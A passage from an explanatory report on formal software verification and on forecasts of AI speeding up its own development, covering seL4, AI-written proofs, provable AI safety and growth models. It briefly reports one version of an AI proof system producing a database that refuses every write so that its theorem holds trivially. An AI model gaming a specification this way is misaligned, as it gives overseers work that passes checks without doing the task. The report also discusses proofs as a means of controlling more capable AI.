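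The specification also has to cover everything that matters. Chlipala gives the example of an email server whose specification lets it list an employee's messages in any order. The server could meet that specification and still choose an order that reveals something about the boss's inbox. Its response time could also reveal secrets. A compiler that serves several customers could leak one customer's code in the same ways. CryptOpt avoids timing leaks by making only changes that keep memory accesses independent of secret data, but the theorem about its output does not cover timing.

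### Which speedups a proof can cover

An optimisation is well suited to proof because the slower program can serve as the specification. The proof must show that the faster program gives the same output for every input. This works for many changes to code, such as accessing memory in a better order or dividing work among processor cores.

AI programs complicate this because they mostly use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. Subtracting first gives (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1. CryptOpt's checker can reorder sums because it deals with whole numbers. A kernel that adds floating-point numbers in a different order may give slightly different results, so its specification has to set a maximum error.

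Many savings in AI training deliberately change what the program computes:

| Change | Same results? | What a proof could show |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code with the same arithmetic | Yes | The old and new programs are equivalent |
| A different order of floating-point additions | Almost | The difference stays within a limit |
| A narrower number format | No | The rounding error of a calculation stays within a limit |
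| A new architecture or training method | No | The code carries out the new method correctly |
| Better training data | No | The code processes the data as specified |

A transformer is not equivalent to an LSTM, and a model trained on better text is meant to give different answers from the old one. A proof can show that the code for a new architecture has no bugs, but developers have to train models to find out whether the architecture learns more from the same compute.

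In Byrnes's rough breakdown of the fall in the cost of training GPT-2, only the factor of 2.5 from tuning is the kind of change that a proof of equivalence can cover, and even some of that may come from narrower number formats. Changes that such a proof can cover therefore account for at most a fifth of the software saving on a logarithmic scale.

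## Why large software systems are hard to verify

CryptOpt's checker only has to handle short, simple functions. An operating system or a web browser has millions of lines of code, and its parts constantly change each other's data. Proofs exist for whole working systems, but only much smaller ones.

### What it took to verify seL4

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that passes messages between programs and controls what memory and devices each can use. A bug in the kernel can damage anything on the computer, because the hardware doesn't restrict what the kernel does. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long, or almost 27 lines of proof for each line it covered.

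*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and verifying it took 20.5. Nine of the verification years went into general tools that other projects can use. The researchers estimate that a team could now write and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. A standard model for estimating software effort predicts 4 person-years for the same code without any proof, so verification would double the effort. A later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, puts the cost of verified software at five times that of good ordinary engineering. That figure may include the original research, since the 22.7 person-years first spent on the kernel and its proof are 5.7 times the model's prediction.

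The main theorem is that the C code never does anything its specification forbids. Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must remain true after every operation. For example, one invariant might be that no program appears twice in the list of programs waiting to run. The team then proved that programs can't read or change each other's data without permission. These security proofs took much less work because the team could reason about the short specification instead of the code.

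Before verification of the C code began, testing and everyday use had found 16 defects in it. The team found another 144 during the proof. Many were typos or misreadings of the design, and one was a check that compared a hardware signal with the wrong value.

The verified seL4 kernel is also fast. Sending a message from one program to another takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but redoing the proof for every small optimisation isn't always worth the effort.

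The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, which also claims that nobody has found a violation of a proven property since 2009.

### From thousands of lines to millions

The Linux kernel and Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, each have tens of millions of lines. A system with 30 million lines would be 4,000 times as large as the verified part of seL4. If the effort grew in proportion to the code, the proof would take 4,000 × 6 person-years = 24,000 person-years.

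The effort may grow faster than that. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one) from seL4 and two other large projects. It found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, measured by the number of different definitions the statement depends on. If a statement that depends on 100 definitions takes 500 lines to prove, one that depends on 200 would take about 2,000.

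One plausible reason large systems are hard to verify is that the proof has to show that each operation preserves each invariant. A system with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 cases to prove. A system twice as large might have 20 of each, and therefore 400 cases.

Klein and colleagues combine this result with two others from seL4. The specification grows in proportion to the code, and the effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together these suggest that the effort grows with the square of a system's size, so the 30-million-line system would take

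4,000² × 6 = 96 million person-years

This figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and Klein and colleagues are cautious about the square law itself. The three studies measured different things, and the number of definitions in a lemma doesn't measure the size of a whole system. The data often fit the law much less well until the researchers excluded definitions that a proof never used. A wider study found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 collections of proofs, though software verification was well represented among them.

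If a square law holds, dividing a system into independent parts greatly reduces the work of proving it correct. Proving 4,000 separate parts the size of seL4 would again take 24,000 person-years instead of 96 million. But this works only if the parts are independent, and in most large programs they are not.

Engineers can also leave most of a system unverified and use a verified kernel to contain it. Boeing has flown an autonomous helicopter whose mission computer runs the verified kernel seL4, with Linux in a separate compartment. In a security test, professional attackers started with full control of Linux but couldn't break out to affect the critical parts. The compartment protects the rest of the helicopter from bugs in Linux, but it doesn't make Linux more reliable. A program that does its useful work inside such a compartment can still give wrong answers.

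### Bugs around the proof

A proof depends on a specification and on assumptions about everything the verified code uses. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how well these hold up. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16:

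| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | The specification didn't ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once |

One of the bugs broke the property that Chapar's developers had proved. Chapar is supposed to ensure that anyone who sees a reply can also see the message it answers. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a protocol that can deliver a packet twice. Suppose one user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and a second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply". If the packet with "NA" arrives again, the server overwrites "Request" with "NA", and a third user sees the reply but not the request.

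Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified research prototypes and found no bugs in their protocols, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The proofs seem to have eliminated the errors that are hardest to find by testing. The 16 bugs the researchers did find were mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code, so testers know where to look, and the researchers' own testing tool finds 13 of them. However, three prototypes are a small sample.

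Specifications become a bigger problem as systems grow. A specification for a browser would have to say how every web page should look and behave, including pages that break the rules. A specification that long could easily contain mistakes of its own. Developers can look for these mistakes by proving short, general statements about the specification. When the team behind the seL4 kernel tried to prove that programs can't leak information to each other, they found leaks that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The proof now lists how users must configure seL4 to prevent these leaks.

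Verification can shorten the list of components that must be trusted, but it can't eliminate the list. In 2014 the seL4 proofs still depended on the hardware, start-up code, hand-written assembly and cache management being correct. They no longer depended on the compiler being correct, because the team had also checked the machine code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this check for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

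The proof checker can be wrong too. Lean's developers, whose programming language has a built-in proof checker, said in a June 2026 talk that anyone can write an independent checker for Lean proofs and submit it to a public site. If one checker accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. Extra checkers don't help with a mistake in the specification, because they all check the proof against the same specification.

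Testing also relies on such assumptions, as Klein and colleagues point out. It assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones and that the test machine behaves like the machines people will use.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, so developers have to repair it whenever they change the code. Klein and colleagues recorded what this cost for seL4:

| Change | Work to program it | Work to repair the proof |
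|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| A new call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a month |
| Interrupts and new memory management | Several months | 1.5 to 2 years |
| A single-use permission to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code, but it took a lot of work to verify because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel depended on. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of the effort needed to verify it.

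Optimisations are usually among the easier changes to verify because they leave the program's visible behaviour unchanged. Even so, one major optimisation, a fast path for sending messages, took five person-months to verify. Sometimes a proof makes an optimisation simpler. In one case, the team knew from the invariants that most of a 20-line change was unnecessary, and reduced it to a single line.

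Better tools could make verification less work. Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in the programming language Rust and verifying it with Lean. According to the Lean talk, the proofs adapt as engineers add optimisations for particular processors. The talk quotes Son Ho, who works on the library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The talk promotes Lean and gives no measurements to support his claim.

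### Proof tools that slow down

Even when a proof is easy, the software that builds it can be too slow. Andres Erbsen, one of the developers of Fiat Cryptography, reduced this problem to a tiny test. A program reads a number b and copies it to a. Then it repeats two instructions n times:

a := a + a

a := a − b

Since a equals b at the start, the first instruction changes a to 2b and the second changes it back to b. The task is to prove that a still equals b at the end. Every round needs the same simple argument, so a proof for 1,000 rounds should take 10 times as long as a proof for 100.

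With Lean's standard tools it took longer than that, probably because after each instruction the tool has to prove a statement that contains the whole rest of the program. If it processes the whole statement each time, the work grows with about the square of the program's length, so a program ten times as long takes about 100 times as long to verify. Rocq, the checker used for CryptOpt and Fiat Cryptography, has the same scaling problem.

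Lean's developers responded with SymM, a new framework that shares the repeated parts of statements and reuses earlier simplifications. In Erbsen's test, its running time grew only in proportion to n, up to 1,000 rounds. The developers also moved Velvet, a verification tool written in Lean, to SymM. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, a widely used verifier, but in preliminary results after the move it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These gains come from ordinary software engineering, and the developers say that without them, verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal would be too slow.

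### Rice's theorem

Verification also has a mathematical limit. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

No checker can always tell whether a program, such as the averaging program from the previous section, returns the correct average of two numbers. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then returns the correct average. The new program is correct exactly when P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

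The theorem means that any automatic checker will fail on some programs, including correct ones. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and programmers can write code that is easy to reason about. The seL4 team, for example, used only simple features in its prototype and proved that every function in it finishes.

Short programs can also be very hard to verify. A few lines of code could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving that the search never succeeds would require proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Klein and colleagues cite this as a reason no formula can reliably predict how much work every proof will take.

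### Proofs written by AI

AI can reduce the human work behind all these figures. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, built a system, IDS, that writes a program and its proof together. Coding agents usually finish the program first. If its design makes the proof too hard, they find out only at the end. IDS works in small steps:

1. An AI agent writes part of the program and part of the proof, and marks the gaps with placeholders.
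2. Rocq checks whether everything written so far is consistent.
3. If it is, the agent fills in another gap. If not, it repairs the step or goes back to an earlier version.
4. When the agent gets stuck, a second agent suggests a lemma or restarts the work with a different design.
5. The system measures the speed of finished programs and uses the results to look for faster designs.

Agarwal and colleagues tested IDS on seven specifications for databases that keep copies on several computers. They gave the same task to two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Each had three attempts:

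| What the database must guarantee | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | Time and cost with IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users see their own changes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 hours, $52 |
| Each user's changes take effect in order | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 hours, $58 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 hours, $93 |
| Users never go back to seeing older data | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 hours, $102 |
| Nobody sees an effect without its cause (Chapar's specification) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 hours, $148 |
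| The same guarantee, in a new specification | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 hours, $155 |
| The same guarantee, for chosen topics only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 hours, $136 |

Experts had needed 9 to 12 months for the Chapar proof. IDS first stored all of a computer's data as one large object and got stuck, because every step of the proof then involved every piece of data. It started again with a small table for each key, which split the proof into one easy case per key. The new program handled up to three times as many operations per second as one of Chapar's hand-written versions. This supports Chlipala's view that a program can be both proven correct and fast, since the search could try more designs than people have time to prove.

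The comparison with ordinary agents has limits. Those agents had fixed budgets of time and money, so some might have succeeded with more. Six of the seven specifications come from Agarwal and colleagues themselves. Chapar's original proof was also public, so the models may have seen it in training.

IDS also did well on benchmarks in which an AI system has to write short programs with proofs. It solved 176 of 189 tasks in VERINA, up from a previous best of 38, and 65 of 77 in AlgoVeri, up from 31. It solved all 62 in CloverBench. Newer models probably account for much of the improvement, because even the weakest cut-down version of IDS solved 110 of the VERINA tasks. The tasks in all three benchmarks involve single functions and algorithms, so the results are weak evidence about programs with millions of lines.

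Humans still have to write the specification, which Agarwal and colleagues call the largest open problem. Their seven specifications don't cover adding computers to a running system or recovering from faults. AI agents can also satisfy a specification in useless ways. One version of IDS produced a database that refused every write, which made the theorem trivially true. The full system has an extra check for such solutions. Like the original Chapar proof, the proof doesn't cover the network code that connects the computers, where Fonseca and colleagues found Chapar's serious bugs.

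AI has also helped with larger proofs. The Lean talk describes a verification of the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker rejects unsafe uses of memory. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days with Anthropic's Claude. He estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, or roughly four to five times as long. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself.

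In another project, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original, as long as the data fits within a size limit. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't show that compression makes files smaller or that other programs can read the compressed files. A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy the theorem. The proof applies only to the Lean version, not to the C code that people already use.

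### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI can now write code much faster than anyone can verify it. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claude agents in parallel, which wrote the first complete version in about two days, and the whole project took 11 days.

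Nobody proved that the new version behaves like the old one. Two AI reviewers looked for mistakes in each change before the agents saved it. According to Sumner, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks) could run on both versions because it didn't depend on the language they were written in. Sumner also reports spending most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process when something went wrong.

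The Rust compiler also rejects many memory errors, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. But a program can be free of memory errors and still give wrong answers.

So far the approach seems to have worked. On 19 July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Wide use without obvious trouble is good evidence that the new Bun handles common tasks correctly, but weak evidence that it handles rare inputs correctly.

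A full proof would have been a far larger project than the translation. At seL4's original ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of code, it would need about 14 million lines, more than ten times the length of all the seL4 proofs today. At 6 person-years for every 7,500 lines of code, it would take over 400 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. AI would have to cut that work several thousandfold to finish a proof in the 11 days that the translation took. Developers will probably keep testing most software and proving only small parts where a mistake would be very expensive.

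### Could anyone prove an AI system safe?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that people can reliably control AI systems smarter than themselves only if those systems provably meet human requirements. They propose extending proof-carrying code to powerful, untrusted AI systems, which would have to supply a proof with every program they write. Because a neural network's abilities lie in billions of learned numbers, they propose using AI tools to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They also want hardware that runs only programs with valid proofs.

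Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof concerns symbols, while the worst dangers of AI are in the physical world. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a harmful virus, for example, the specification would have to define which sequences are harmful, and that depends on how the human body responds to each one. Nobody has a model of the body accurate enough to predict this, or the measurements such a model would need. Dickson doesn't expect AI to solve this problem before AI itself becomes dangerous.

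An earlier paper, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reached a similar conclusion. It predicted that building AI systems with built-in proofs of correctness would be "difficult, if not impossible" in many situations, partly because of undecidability, the problem behind Rice's theorem, and partly because the systems' environments are hard to model.

The two sides are partly talking about different guarantees. A proof that an AI program can't read certain files or send data except through one channel needs no theory of human biology. seL4 already provides guarantees of this kind, assuming that the hardware works. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is now working with Signal and Lean's developers to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code, which can also be specified precisely in mathematical terms. Dickson's objection is much stronger against a promise that an AI system will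 never cause harm, because nobody can yet write a specification for that, and AI that finds proofs faster doesn't solve this problem.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* also mentions a more modest design, Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone component with a simple, verified backup. The backup can take over only if something detects the failure in time, and it is easier to detect that a helicopter has left its flight path than that a language model has given subtly wrong advice.

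## Whether better AI software speeds up its own improvement

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI, such as writing code, running tests and constructing proofs. If they could do all of it, a gain in software efficiency would let the same chips run more AI systems on research, so the next gain could come sooner. But each gain uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress would speed up only if the extra research more than made up for that difficulty.

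Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this for Forethought with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Suppose one researcher has to write two papers to double software efficiency, which takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first time, the pace stays the same.

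### The growth model

Economists use a general formula for this. If A is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve software half as fast once its efficiency has doubled.

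As long as people do the research, L doesn't depend on A, and progress slows unless laboratories keep hiring. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

Take λ = 1. If r is 1.2, β is 0.83 and the exponent is 0.17, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 12%. If r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and the exponent is −0.25, so each doubling cuts the growth rate by 16%.

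If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, then at r = 1.2, twelve doublings take about seven months and make the software 4,096 times as efficient. The formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine months, so it must break down before then. At r = 0.8, the pace halves with every four doublings, but software still becomes about 115 times as efficient in the first year. So if r is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but it can still be very fast for a year.

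### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r from the period in which people did the work. If labour and efficiency both grew at steady rates, the benefit of extra labour must have exactly cancelled the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

If the number of researchers doubled every 12 months and efficiency doubled every 10, for example, r would be 1.2.

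Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field with good data. Epoch AI estimated r there at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, measuring labour by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

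All these figures come from years in which researchers had more computing power every year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden start with the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it for AI researchers on fixed hardware:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
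| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limit by 2030 | 1.2 |

They give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, and about a 60% chance of being above 1.

Most of the adjustments are judgements. To double the figure to 2.8, for instance, they had to decide how many extra copies of an AI researcher are worth as much as a more capable one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the downward adjustments but neither of the two upward ones, r would have been about 0.4. That would be too pessimistic, because a more capable AI surely does better research. But nobody has measured how much better, and r could be above or below 1 depending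 on the answer.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They assume a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies of an AI, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress speeds up much less because copies duplicate work and experiments still need compute. In their formula, faster thinking multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and extra copies multiply it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a combined speedup of 15 times. Estimates based on surveys and interviews of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, since earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

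After this initial jump, the pace changes slowly. Davidson and Houlden use 0.3 where the example above used λ = 1, so at r = 1.2 each doubling of software raises the pace by a factor of

2^(0.3 × (1 − 1/1.2)) ≈ 1.035

or 3.5% instead of 12%. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the way, measured in doublings, and progress then slows down.

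How long the acceleration lasts therefore depends on how much further software can improve. As in the earlier estimate of 13 orders of magnitude, the benchmark is the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, four orders of magnitude more than a person needs. They estimate that this gap could be two to six orders of magnitude, and add another four to ten for AI learning more efficiently than people do.

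The largest item in that second part is a guess that the brain gets too little data for its size. Under the Chinchilla balance, a model should train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, counting each second as one. If the Chinchilla balance applied to brains, a smaller brain with more data could reach the same ability with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. Davidson and Houlden admit that brains might follow a completely different rule. A second of sight and hearing also contains far more information than a token, so the shortage of data may be much smaller than they calculate.

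Their simulations give these chances of compressing several years of AI progress into a shorter time:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, with chips and software both improving. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of this progress came from software, so if hardware stays fixed, it takes six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

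The forecast depends on the initial speedup at least as much as on r. If software progress becomes six times as fast and stays that fast for a year, that is enough for the three years of progress, without further acceleration. If each doubling within the forecast's range of 2 to 32 is equally likely, the chance of at least a sixfold speedup is 60%, almost the same as the forecast's probability for the three years. A much smaller initial speedup would therefore make the three years much less likely, even if r is slightly above 1.

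New models also take months to train, which could hold up the process. But developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain cuts training time to a third and leaves a tenfold gain for improving the model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results hardly changed.

The 57% also assumes that AI can already do all AI research and that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal reviews. Forecasters expected much less without the first assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which METR asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave it 8%.

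### Weak measures and missing experience

The number of researchers is a poor measure of research labour, and r depends heavily on who is counted. According to Tadepalli, the staff of leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only 23% a year. If software efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, his central estimate, r would be about 1.1 with the first figure and 4.4 with the second. If compute for experiments also counts as an input, r falls to 0.8. A head count also ignores changes in the average researcher's ability.

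The measure of output is just as uncertain, since estimates of software progress range from a few-fold to tenfold or more a year. If staff grew 2.4-fold a year, r would be 1.3 with threefold software progress and 2.6 with tenfold.

Nobody has observed a large AI workforce improving software on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden's assumption that r falls steadily is one possibility among many. They say returns could collapse long before software reaches its limit, perhaps because the remaining improvements need huge experiments. Returns could also stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

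Past estimates may also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. A historical estimate made while T was growing would miss this ceiling.

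They also give a reason why the ceiling might not apply. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, developers could look for methods that get more out of smaller runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how successful that search would be.

### When AI can do only part of the research

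In the growth model above, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. He shows that progress can keep accelerating with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

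If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research can't exceed what people could do alone by more than a factor of

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, research can become at most about 6 times as productive when AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370 times as productive when it can do 90% of them.

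If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the chips still run the same number of AI researchers, who have to divide their time among more tasks. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 people, total research can't exceed the work of the human staff plus those 1,000, however many tasks AI can do.

Tadepalli calculates a separate value of r for each kind of progress. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, or more precisely

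ln(2.51) / ln(2.36) ≈ 1.07

which is barely above 1. For capability he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a value of 3.45.

Both values are based on little data. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to all 27 tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30%, which would reduce the value for capability to about 1.4.

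The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3.2-fold a year for running open-weight models, which alone would give an r of 1.36. Another estimate would give an r of only 0.1, because it covers just the training improvements that don't depend on scale, and these raised efficiency 2.6-fold over 11 years.

To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times:

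| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the draws, which is a sturdier result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

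The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could make acceleration harder. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make acceleration easier. AI never takes over all the tasks in this model, so the model can't show what would happen after full automation.

### How much AI helps its own development now

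Cunningham and colleagues look at how much current AI systems contribute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and multiply three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research per index point × 6.5

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and the index, and means that a model gains one point from roughly 15% more effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least

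1/6.5 ≈ 15%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

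4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on the rate of software progress. If software improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But the 9% is probably too high, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or fast, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal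 coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Other figures from the laboratories show that researchers use AI much more than before. At Anthropic, the lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of the cases compared, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, because some of the code may be less useful and most research also involves waiting for experiments.

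Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. According to Tadepalli, it divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time staff spend on them, and rated how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and didn't publish the list, so outsiders can't check the figure.

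The 26% is also compatible with a modest effect on the pace of research. If it were the share of tasks that AI could do alone, and AI did no other work, then under Tadepalli's formula research would become at most 2.2 times as productive, even with unlimited AI labour. The share's rapid rise since February matters more than its level, because the limit rises steeply as the share grows.

Giving current AI systems more time doesn't yet replace better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% of speedup had taken roughly $2,500 of labour from human contributors. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence about what newer systems could do with a larger budget.

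Even if progress begins to accelerate, it may soon slow again. If AI can improve only some of the steps in developing a model, the other steps limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, as in tuning code. It may help less with new model designs, which researchers have to test by training models.

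## Whether experiments need more chips

The growth model in the previous section treats research labour as the only input to software progress. But AI researchers also need compute, because they have to train models to test their ideas. If AI systems took over the research, a laboratory could soon have far more ideas than its chips could test.

### Why research needs compute

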